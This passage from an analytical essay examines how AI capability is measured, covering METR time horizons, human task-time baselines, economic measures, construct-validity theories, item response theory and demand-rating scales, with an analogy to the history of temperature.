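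How much longer one model's horizon is than another's also depends on the success rate that testers choose. At 50 percent, Opus 4.6's horizon is about 2.5 times as long as Opus 4.5's. At 80 percent, by Lewis's figures, it is about 1.4 times as long. The ratio would be the same at every success rate if both models had the same β, but METR fits a separate β to each model.

When each model has a separate β, a model can also do at least as well as another on every task and still receive a lower horizon, which violates dominance. Lewis edited the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every short task it had failed, and its 50 percent horizon fell by about a quarter. The edit made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length. Holding β fixed prevents this, because extra successes can then only raise the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian report that giving all models the same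 β also predicted results on new tasks better by nearly every measure they tried.

### Whose two hours?

The number of hours a task takes depends on who does it. METR's contractors were skilled but did not know the project, so METR describes a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer, rather than for someone who already works on the code.

Kwa and colleagues compared maintainers and contractors on real repairs to METR's own software. The maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, so the length of the task depended on who did it. The AI models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better. That makes the contractors' times more useful for predicting what models can do, but it doesn't make the maintainer's 5 minutes incorrect.

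Maintainers' speed advantage differs from task to task, so timing them instead can change both the models' time horizons and how quickly those horizons double. If maintainers were ten times faster at every task, every horizon would be a tenth as long, but the ratios between models and the doubling time would stay the same.

On another set of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified, annotators had estimated how long an engineer familiar with the code would need. Kwa and colleagues had contractors try six of the tasks:

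| Group of tasks | Annotators' estimate | Contractors' average |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 3.9 minutes | 32.9 minutes |
| Harder | 120 minutes | 131.6 minutes |
| Harder group compared with easiest | 31 times as long | 4 times as long |

On SWE-bench Verified, using the annotators' time estimates, o1's horizon was 62 times as long as that of the older Claude 3 Opus. On METR's tasks it was only 6 times as long. For models from 2024, horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified and about every 143 days on METR's tasks. The two sets contain different work, so the time estimates may not explain the whole difference, but low estimates for the easiest tasks make horizons appear to grow faster.

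The treatment of people's failed attempts also affects measured time horizons. METR paid people for up to 8 hours on a task, but when Kwa and colleagues applied the same 50 percent method to the people, their horizon was only about 1.5 hours. The researchers think this is too low because the payment scheme encouraged people to give up early and move on. Leaving out the failures also creates a bias by making hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that including them raised models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

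ErnestScribbler also found that an error as large as the usual spread between people would lengthen or shorten horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. However, ErnestScribbler could not check whether stronger people had taken the harder tasks. If they had, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

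Timing people on very long tasks is expensive. *BRIDGE* proposes estimating difficulty from AI models' results, calibrating the estimates against tasks with known human times, and predicting how long people would need for the rest. This would save a lot of money. But if testers used the predicted times to measure a model's horizon, the unit of measurement would depend partly on AI models' results.

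### What a price adds

Money has a true zero as well, and a dollar is worth the same whether it pays for legal advice or programming. There are several ways to measure a model in dollars or in the work it saves:

| Measure | What it tells us | What can change it without changing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay | The most a buyer would give for the model | The buyer's income and the other products on sale |
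| Wages replaced | What people would have cost for the same work | Who would have done the work, and their pay |
| Productivity | How much more people produce with the model | The rest of their job and how they use the model |
| Revenue | What customers actually paid | Prices and the number of customers |

Prices provide an exchange rate between different kinds of work, which capability lacks. Suppose model A would save a company $300 a month on legal work, and model B would save it $500 a month on programming. B is worth $200 a month more to this company, and the comparison doesn't require anyone to decide how much legal work should count relative to programming. A might be worth more to a company with more legal work, and both companies' rankings would be correct.

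The difficulty returns when we add up what many buyers would pay. If one bank would pay $10,000 more for A than for B, and 500 students would each pay $10 more for B, A comes out $5,000 ahead. Adding up dollars gives more weight to the needs of people who can pay more. That is useful for a company deciding what to sell, but a poor reason to say that A is more capable.

Willingness to pay also depends on the alternatives. A company might pay up to $1,000 a month for a model if it had no alternative. If another developer then releases a model nearly as good for $100, the company will pay only slightly more than $100 for the first model, even though that model is as capable as before.

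A time horizon can be converted into money by multiplying it by a wage, but the result still depends on whose time is counted. Kwa and colleagues used $143.61 an hour, based on the average salary of Google engineers at a certain level. At that rate, more than 80 percent of the models' successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would have cost. The repair that took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes would cost $12 at the same rate if the maintainer's time is counted, or $194 if the contractor's is.

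Someone also has to check the model's work, which took maintainers 3.5 minutes on average. If a maintainer would otherwise make the repair and has to redo every failed attempt, even a free model saves time only if it succeeds more than 3.5/5, or 70 percent, of the time. If the company would otherwise pay the contractor, the model needs to succeed only about 4 percent of the time, so the same model could be worth using at one company and not at the other.

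Productivity studies avoid some of this by comparing how much people get done with and without AI. Their results depend on how much of the whole job AI speeds up. If programming takes up 40 percent of an engineer's week and AI makes it five times faster, the week's work takes 68 percent as long as before, so the engineer gets about 1.5 times as much done. Lewis notes that while the best time horizons rose from about 1 hour to about 5, the effect METR measured on software engineers went from a 20 percent slowdown to a 20 percent speed-up, with many caveats. An employer therefore can't infer from a fivefold rise in the time horizon how much more the staff will produce.

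It is even harder to measure how much AI speeds up research. Newsroom America describes a METR study as claiming that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. "Twice as fast" is an empirical claim if people can agree on what counts as a given amount of progress, but outsiders can't properly check the claim about Anthropic.

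Revenue is easier to count, but it depends on prices as well as output. If a company sells 100 AI-written reports at $50 one year and 300 at $10 the next, its output triples while its revenue falls from $5,000 to $3,000. We can hold prices fixed to measure output, but if a company sells several products whose prices change by different amounts, the growth rate depends on which year's prices we use. A revenue trend also isn't safe to extend just because revenue has a true zero. One reader of Lewis's essay calculated that on its current path, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

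Lewis nevertheless considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI progress, because people know why they care about them. Almost everyone would care if unemployment doubled, whereas a score of 300 on Epoch AI's index would need explaining. That is a good reason to track economic effects, but it doesn't make them measures of capability, since a model can go unused for a year while businesses learn what to do with it.

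Epoch AI describes a more direct test, Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and runs. If two agents each ran it for a year, we could compare their profits in dollars without choosing a scale. But to credit the difference to the agents, we would have to allow for changes in rent, weather and competition, and decide which of those changes made running the café a different task.

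## Whether there is a capability behind the scores

If we credit one agent's higher profit to the agent and not to the weather, we assume that the agent has something, usually called capability, that stays the same when the weather changes. The argument about AI leaves this out because, under its first premise, comparing capabilities is just comparing performance on the same task.

Parupudi's experiment with option labels shows why this matters. The model gemma4-31b answered 88 percent of the exam questions correctly when letters labeled the options, but at most 61 percent when digits did. Nobody changed the model in between. If capability is only performance on a task, gemma4-31b is good at one task and worse at another, and there is nothing more to explain. If capability lies behind performance, we can ask which score is better evidence of what the model knows. Four accounts of capability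 treat the two exams differently:

| What a capability is | Are the letter and digit exams the same task? |
|---|---|
| Reliable success when the model tries | Stipulated, by choosing what counts as the question and as success |
| Something in the model that causes its scores | Discovered, by finding out whether the same thing causes both scores |
| A place in a network of tested relations | Discovered, once researchers have chosen a network |
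| A convenient summary of scores | Stipulated |

### Success when the model tries

An old view in philosophy is that a person can do something if they would succeed if they tried. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply this view to AI. In their version, a model can do X if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across a range of questions whenever it tries. The conditions include the wording of the prompt and the settings for choosing the model's next word.

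They don't assume that models have intentions. A model counts as trying to do X if aiming at X is the best explanation of its output, and they propose to check this by changing the input. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is trying to add, its answer should change when we replace 23 with 24, and should stay the same when we rephrase the question as "the sum of 23 and 34". Now suppose the user first tells the model to output 57 whatever the question. The model still gives the right answer to the original question, but it also outputs 57 when we change 23 to 24, so we have no evidence that it can add. The same check can detect a model that has memorized a benchmark, because the memorized answers don't fit new questions.

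On this account, option labels are usually test conditions. Gemma4-31b succeeds with letters, so its lower score with digits is a failure of performance, not competence. Harding and Sharadin add that identical conditions can hold one model back more than another, so testers should look for the conditions under which each model does best. Both gemma4-31b and qwen3-14b scored higher with letters than with digits, so qwen3-14b's wins over gemma4-31b with digits would no longer count.

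The first premise then looks too strict, since a comparison can be fair even if the two models take differently formatted tests. But testers must still decide how to generate questions and what counts as success before they can look for the best conditions. If they want to measure knowledge of history and science, the labels on the answer options are conditions. If they want to measure the ability to fill in forms with numbered options, the digits are part of the task, and gemma4-31b is bad at it. Sometimes a success rule is clearly faulty. After an update in 2023, GPT-4 formatted its code slightly differently, and the scoring rule made this superficial change look like a decline in its performance on a coding task.

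The check for whether a model is trying to answer is hard to apply to gemma4-31b. Changing the option labels from letters to digits leaves the question the same, so a model that is trying to answer it should keep choosing the same option. On at least 27 percent of the questions, gemma4-31b went from a right answer to a wrong or unreadable one. A strict tester would discard those right answers and judge the model on the rest. Harding and Sharadin would count only the changes that a model could meet in actual use, so the digit results wouldn't count for a model that will only ever see letters. That is sensible, but it makes the verdict depend on the model's intended use.

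Harding and Sharadin's account offers an answer to the trouble over Claude Fable 5's refusals. A model behind a perfect content filter keeps its general ability to produce whatever the filter blocks, but it lacks that ability in the product people use. Testers who ran "pure" and "practical" evaluations were therefore measuring different abilities. A model trained so thoroughly to refuse a task that nobody can ever get it to try is a harder case. Perhaps it would succeed if it tried, but most people would say it can't do the task. Harding and Sharadin suggest also requiring that the model have a practically available way to succeed, with availability measured by how likely it is to produce the necessary outputs.

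### A cause of the scores

The psychologist Denny Borsboom argues that a test measures a capability only if the capability exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben (2026) compares this account with its main rivals in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the trait it is said to measure.

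Gemma4-31b had the same knowledge of history and science in both exams, so something else must explain the gap between its scores. The exams test the same capability only if the same mechanism inside the model produces both scores. Researchers could find the components that matter when the model answers with letters, disable them, and check whether its answers with digits also become less accurate. Whether the two tasks are equivalent would then be an empirical finding about the model.

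Freiesleben doubts that researchers can do this for broad capabilities. People who study the inner workings of language models have found mechanisms for particular places and objects, such as Paris and the Golden Gate Bridge, and for addition. They have not found one for reasoning, and it isn't clear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an inner attribute. A defender of the causal account could reply that nobody should then claim to measure reasoning in language models. Freiesleben considers this too restrictive because people find the word "reasoning" useful for describing and predicting what models do.

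The defender could instead identify a capability with a pattern of behavior. But a model's success on logic puzzles doesn't cause its success on questions about other people's beliefs, so the defender would have to give up the claim that a capability causes the scores. The causal account seems most useful for narrow skills. If researchers can identify the mechanism a model uses to add, they can check whether two arithmetic tests both depend on it.

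### A place in a network

In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed defining a trait by its relations to other traits and to things people can observe. They called these relations a *nomological network*, meaning a network of laws. To study reasoning this way, researchers have to state what should and shouldn't correlate with it and then check, but they don't have to find it inside a person or a model.

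Freiesleben argues that this is the best foundation for testing language models, and wants researchers to choose a network before they write any tests. Freiesleben suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has three levels. The bottom level contains narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. The middle level contains broad capabilities, such as reasoning and working memory, and the top level is a general factor that explains why the capabilities are correlated.

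Researchers would then build benchmarks for the narrow tasks. If two independently built benchmarks both test number sequences, models' scores on them should correlate strongly. A weighted average of the task scores gives a score for reasoning, which researchers can check against the rest of the network. Reasoning scores should correlate with working memory (*convergent* evidence) but not with emotional intelligence (*discriminant* evidence). Psychologists find it hard to give the same people many different tests, whereas AI testers can easily run another benchmark on the same models.

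If the letter and digit exams both measure knowledge, their scores should correlate across models, but they can correlate even when one model does much worse on one of the exams. Suppose six models score 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent with letters. If the first five score the same with digits but the best one falls to 60, the correlation is still 0.76, although the best model has dropped to a tie for third place. Testers would learn more by comparing both exams with others. If letter scores correlated with scores on exams where models write their own answers, and digit scores didn't, testers would have evidence that the letter exam is the better measure of knowledge.

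The discriminant check is harder to pass with AI models than with people. Some models are better than others at almost everything, so reasoning scores might rise along with scores for emotional intelligence even if the tests were sound. Researchers would then have to decide whether the tests were flawed or whether a network designed for people doesn't fit models. Freiesleben discusses the same problem with reports that some language models do extremely well at reasoning and badly at working memory, where the results alone can't show whether a test or the theory is wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because AI researchers have only recently begun to validate their benchmarks carefully.

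Changing the network changes what "reasoning" means, so two groups that use different networks are measuring different things and calling them both "reasoning". Within a network, evidence can show that two tests are not equivalent. Evidence can also count against a whole network, though less directly, and more than one network may fit the evidence.

### If there is nothing further

A deflationist holds that "capability" is shorthand for a collection of scores. On this view, Gemma4-31b has one score with letters and another with digits, and no underlying capability beyond them. We can call the exams one task or two, as convenient. The first premise of the argument about AI is then true because there is nothing to compare except scores.

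The psychologists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane developed a less drastic way to avoid asking whether a capability exists behind the scores. They evaluate the conclusions people draw from a score and how they use it. From the score of 88 percent, a buyer could reasonably expect gemma4-31b to do well on similar exams with lettered options, but not on exams with numbered ones. Freiesleben objects that this approach offers little help in working out what a complex term such as "reasoning" means. Kane accepted that researchers usually need a network as well for such terms.

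In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis considers deflation and rejects it because some definitions are plainly worse than others. We may not know exactly what a happy childhood is, but we know it isn't proportional to the dollar value of the birthday presents. Defining musicianship as how fast a person can play notes would also be a mistake. If every definition were only a convention, neither of these would be worse than any other.

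A deflationist could answer that these definitions are merely bad for our purposes. But a summary of scores can also predict badly, and agreeing to use it doesn't fix that. In Lewis's example, football analysts can find statistics that predict winning better than others, even if those statistics never capture everything that makes someone a good footballer. Similarly, one exam score might predict how a model does on a hundred other tests, while another might predict only how it does on the same exam again.

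Lewis's reply works against the claim that any definition will do, but it doesn't show that one definition is best. Several could predict equally well, or each could predict something different that people care about. A deflationist who accepts that summaries have to predict is close to Freiesleben's position, which doesn't require capabilities to exist as separate things inside a model.

### The theory inside a percentage

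Even testers who report a plain percentage have assumed something about capability, according to Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*. When they average the results, they treat capability as average performance on that set of questions and every question as equally informative. Psychologists call this *classical test theory*, and write it as

observed score = true score + random error

Item response theory infers a hidden ability instead, and the two theories can rank the same results differently. Suppose an exam has 20 questions, 10 with a slope of 2 and 10 with a slope of 1. In the standard model with known slopes, each right answer adds the question's slope to a total, and the AI model with the higher total gets the higher ability estimate. Model A answers 6 steep questions and 3 shallow ones correctly, for 9 right answers and a total of 15. Model B answers 4 steep questions and 6 shallow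 ones correctly, for 10 right answers and a total of 14. A therefore gets the higher ability estimate, although B has the higher percentage of right answers.

A third theory describes a test-taker by the skills it has mastered. The problem 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction. Suppose a model with the necessary skills slips up 10 percent of the time, and one without them guesses correctly 20 percent of the time. A model that can only add should then solve this problem 20 percent of the time. On a problem that can be solved with either skill alone, the same model should succeed 90 percent of the time. Testers have to decide whether a problem requires both skills or either one before they can infer skills from answers.

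Jo and Wilson applied four theories to the results of seven small models on eight kinds of task. The rankings from average scores and from item response theory mostly agreed. But two theories based on skills gave noticeably different estimates of social reasoning. In one, a low score for recommending movies could only mean poor social reasoning. The other included world knowledge as a separate skill, which accounted for much of the low score, so the same answers produced higher estimates of social reasoning.

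They conclude that scores from different theories aren't directly comparable. This is right in the sense that a percentage, an ability estimate and a list of mastered skills are different quantities. But different theories can still rank models the same way, and in their experiment the two simplest mostly did. They recommend that testers state what a higher score is supposed to mean and, where possible, repeat the analysis under other plausible theories. If the order stays the same, testers can say which model did better without settling which theory is correct.

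They also point out that wording is a problem for all four theories, because most benchmarks contain each question in only one form. To separate a model's ability from its reaction to that form, they assume that the effects of wording average out to zero over the ways people would naturally ask the question. That average depends on how common each way is. If lettered and numbered exams are equally common, and we take gemma4-31b's scores on them as 88 and 61 percent, its true score is 74.5 percent. If nine exams in ten use letters, it is 85.3 percent. A survey of real exams could supply the proportions, but someone would first have to decide which exams to survey.

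### Rating what each question demands

An athlete who clears 85 percent of their jumps may be excellent or may be choosing low bars. Prunty and colleagues point out that if we know the athlete can clear two meters, we can predict what will happen at other heights. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the difficulty of AI test questions, which corresponds to the height of the bar. They wrote rubrics for rating a question's demands on 18 scales like those that Romero and colleagues used, including logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science, with levels from 0 to 5 and above. They also rated how hard it was to guess the answer.

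The language model GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with those that a panel of five people agreed on. The ratings showed that many benchmarks didn't test what their makers intended. One set of civil service exam questions, meant to test logical reasoning, also made considerable demands on most of the other scales.

To estimate a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues used only questions on which no other demand had a higher level. They fitted a logistic curve and defined the model's ability as the level at which it would succeed half the time. For knowledge of natural science, Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 and answered 62 percent of the relevant questions correctly. If a tester repeated the 699 hardest of those questions 500 times each, the model's average score would fall below 40 percent,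 but its ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each level would stay the same.

The calculation doesn't use other models' results, so two models could take completely different exams and still get comparable ability estimates, as long as testers rated both exams with the same rubrics. The first premise of the argument about AI is therefore false for this kind of comparison, which requires shared scales but not a shared task.

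These scales also make task equivalence easier to test. If the ratings capture what makes questions hard, they should predict which new questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor on the ratings for each of 15 models and compared it with two predictors that used the text of the questions. The table shows how often each predictor assigned a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would give 0.50. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

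| What the predictor used | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Question text, with a trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Question text, as averaged word vectors | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The ratings had no advantage over the trained language model on familiar tasks, but they held up better on unfamiliar benchmarks. This suggests that the scales describe something that different benchmarks share. Predictions were much less reliable for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the figure fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the decline to a shortage of very hard questions. Since o1 answered 84 percent of the whole set correctly, today's models would need a much harder set. The researchers propose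 keeping the present scale and adding a second rubric, covering levels 5 to 10 and above, for questions already at the top of it.

The two versions of the exam given to Gemma4-31b would be a difficult test for these scales. None of the rubrics covers option labels, and a four-option question is as easy to guess with digits as with letters, so both versions would presumably receive the same ratings and the same predicted success rate. Since the model's scores on them are at least 27 points apart, even a prediction halfway between the two would miss each by more than 13 points. Researchers could add a scale for unfamiliar formats, but if they added one after every failed prediction, no result could count against the framework.

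Good predictions also don't show that these scales are the right ones. Zhou and colleagues found that six of their scales predicted success about as well as the full set. Prunty and colleagues started with a different list of 18 capabilities for workplace tasks, including several kinds of memory. Several ways of dividing up capability may therefore work about equally well.

Using a language model to rate the questions that test language models may also be circular. Prunty and colleagues reply that the rating model only applies rubrics written by human experts. This and the agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and people's are good evidence that the ratings match human judgment, but weaker evidence that they capture what makes a question hard for a model.

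Later researchers have put the scales to practical use. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of them to choose smaller sets of test questions, which makes testing cheaper. Prunty and colleagues asked employees to rate how important each capability was, not what level their work required. The resulting scores can therefore show which system looks more suitable, but not whether it is good enough for the work. Prunty and colleagues recommend a trial before anyone relies on a system.

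### Could capability follow temperature?

Much of this work is done in the hope that capability will turn out to be like temperature, which went from a rough order of hot and cold to a scale that appears in physical laws. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis takes this hope seriously but does not expect it to come true soon.

AI testers have some advantages over psychologists. They can repeat a test under controlled conditions, as Regnault did with thermometers. They can also disable parts of a model to see what happens, which raises fewer moral worries than doing the same to a person.

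Researchers can also build on regular patterns in how models improve. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, and researchers measure their errors by *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the piece that came next. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave that piece a 50 percent chance and 0.11 if it gave it a 90 percent chance. According to *scaling laws*, the average loss falls in a regular way as developers use larger models, more data and more computing power. Lewis calls these patterns "pretty lawlike" but compares log loss to reaction time in people. A model with half the loss isn't necessarily twice as capable, just as someone who reacts twice as fast isn't twice as intelligent.

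Thermodynamics supplied temperature with a law that didn't depend on any particular thermometer. An ideal heat engine running between a hot and a cold reservoir turns at most

1 − T_cold / T_hot

of the heat into work, where T is absolute temperature. Between 400 and 300 kelvin that is a quarter, whether the engine uses steam or air. Lewis suggests that *effective compute* might be a first hint of something similar for AI. It measures how much computing power a model needs to match an older one. If a new design needs a tenth as much, it is ten times as efficient, but using the full amount of computing power wouldn't make it ten times as capable. Researchers also have to choose a test on which the two models match, and the efficiency gain might be tenfold on one test and threefold on another.

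The differences between AI measures are larger than those between most early thermometers. Mercury and alcohol thermometers differed by a few degrees, whereas the same AI progress looks like a straight line on Epoch AI's index and an exponential curve when measured by time horizons. Before they had thermometers, people also agreed fairly well about which things were hot, but they disagree much more about how capable AI is.

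Measurement of AI capability has few *fixed points*, which are states, like melting ice, that anyone can reproduce and use to check an instrument. Epoch AI's two reference models set the scale of its index, but they don't mark a natural boundary in capability. Random guessing gives 25 percent on any exam with four options per question, but the ability needed to beat that score depends on the exam. Groups of people are no more stable as a reference, since graduates and online workers get quite different scores.

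Another difficulty is that people design new AI tests around the newest models, whereas melting ice doesn't change when someone makes a better thermometer. Two measures can therefore agree because their makers responded to the same models. Lewis suspects that this explains why both Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons appeared to speed up in 2024. About a quarter of METR's tasks, the easiest ones, are very short actions, and the rest are longer. If a longer task requires many short actions in a row, a small improvement at each step produces a larger rise in success, as in the ten-step calculation. Even steady progress would seem to accelerate when models moved from the short actions to the longer tasks, as they did around the time that reasoning benchmarks were multiplying in Epoch AI's index.

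Lewis presents this as a possibility, and the acceleration may be real. But the agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence than the agreement between Perrin's and Millikan's numbers, because Perrin's and Millikan's methods didn't share a likely source of error.

Researchers could use demand ratings to look for a law that doesn't depend on current models. The main results so far come from a separate predictor for each model, so they don't show that one law holds across models. A stronger test would fix one formula that combines a model's abilities with a question's demands, then use it to predict how later models perform on benchmarks written after the formula was fixed. Most formulas would probably fail. If one kept working for several generations of models while formulas based on other scales didn't, researchers would have a reason beyond convenience to prefer its scale.
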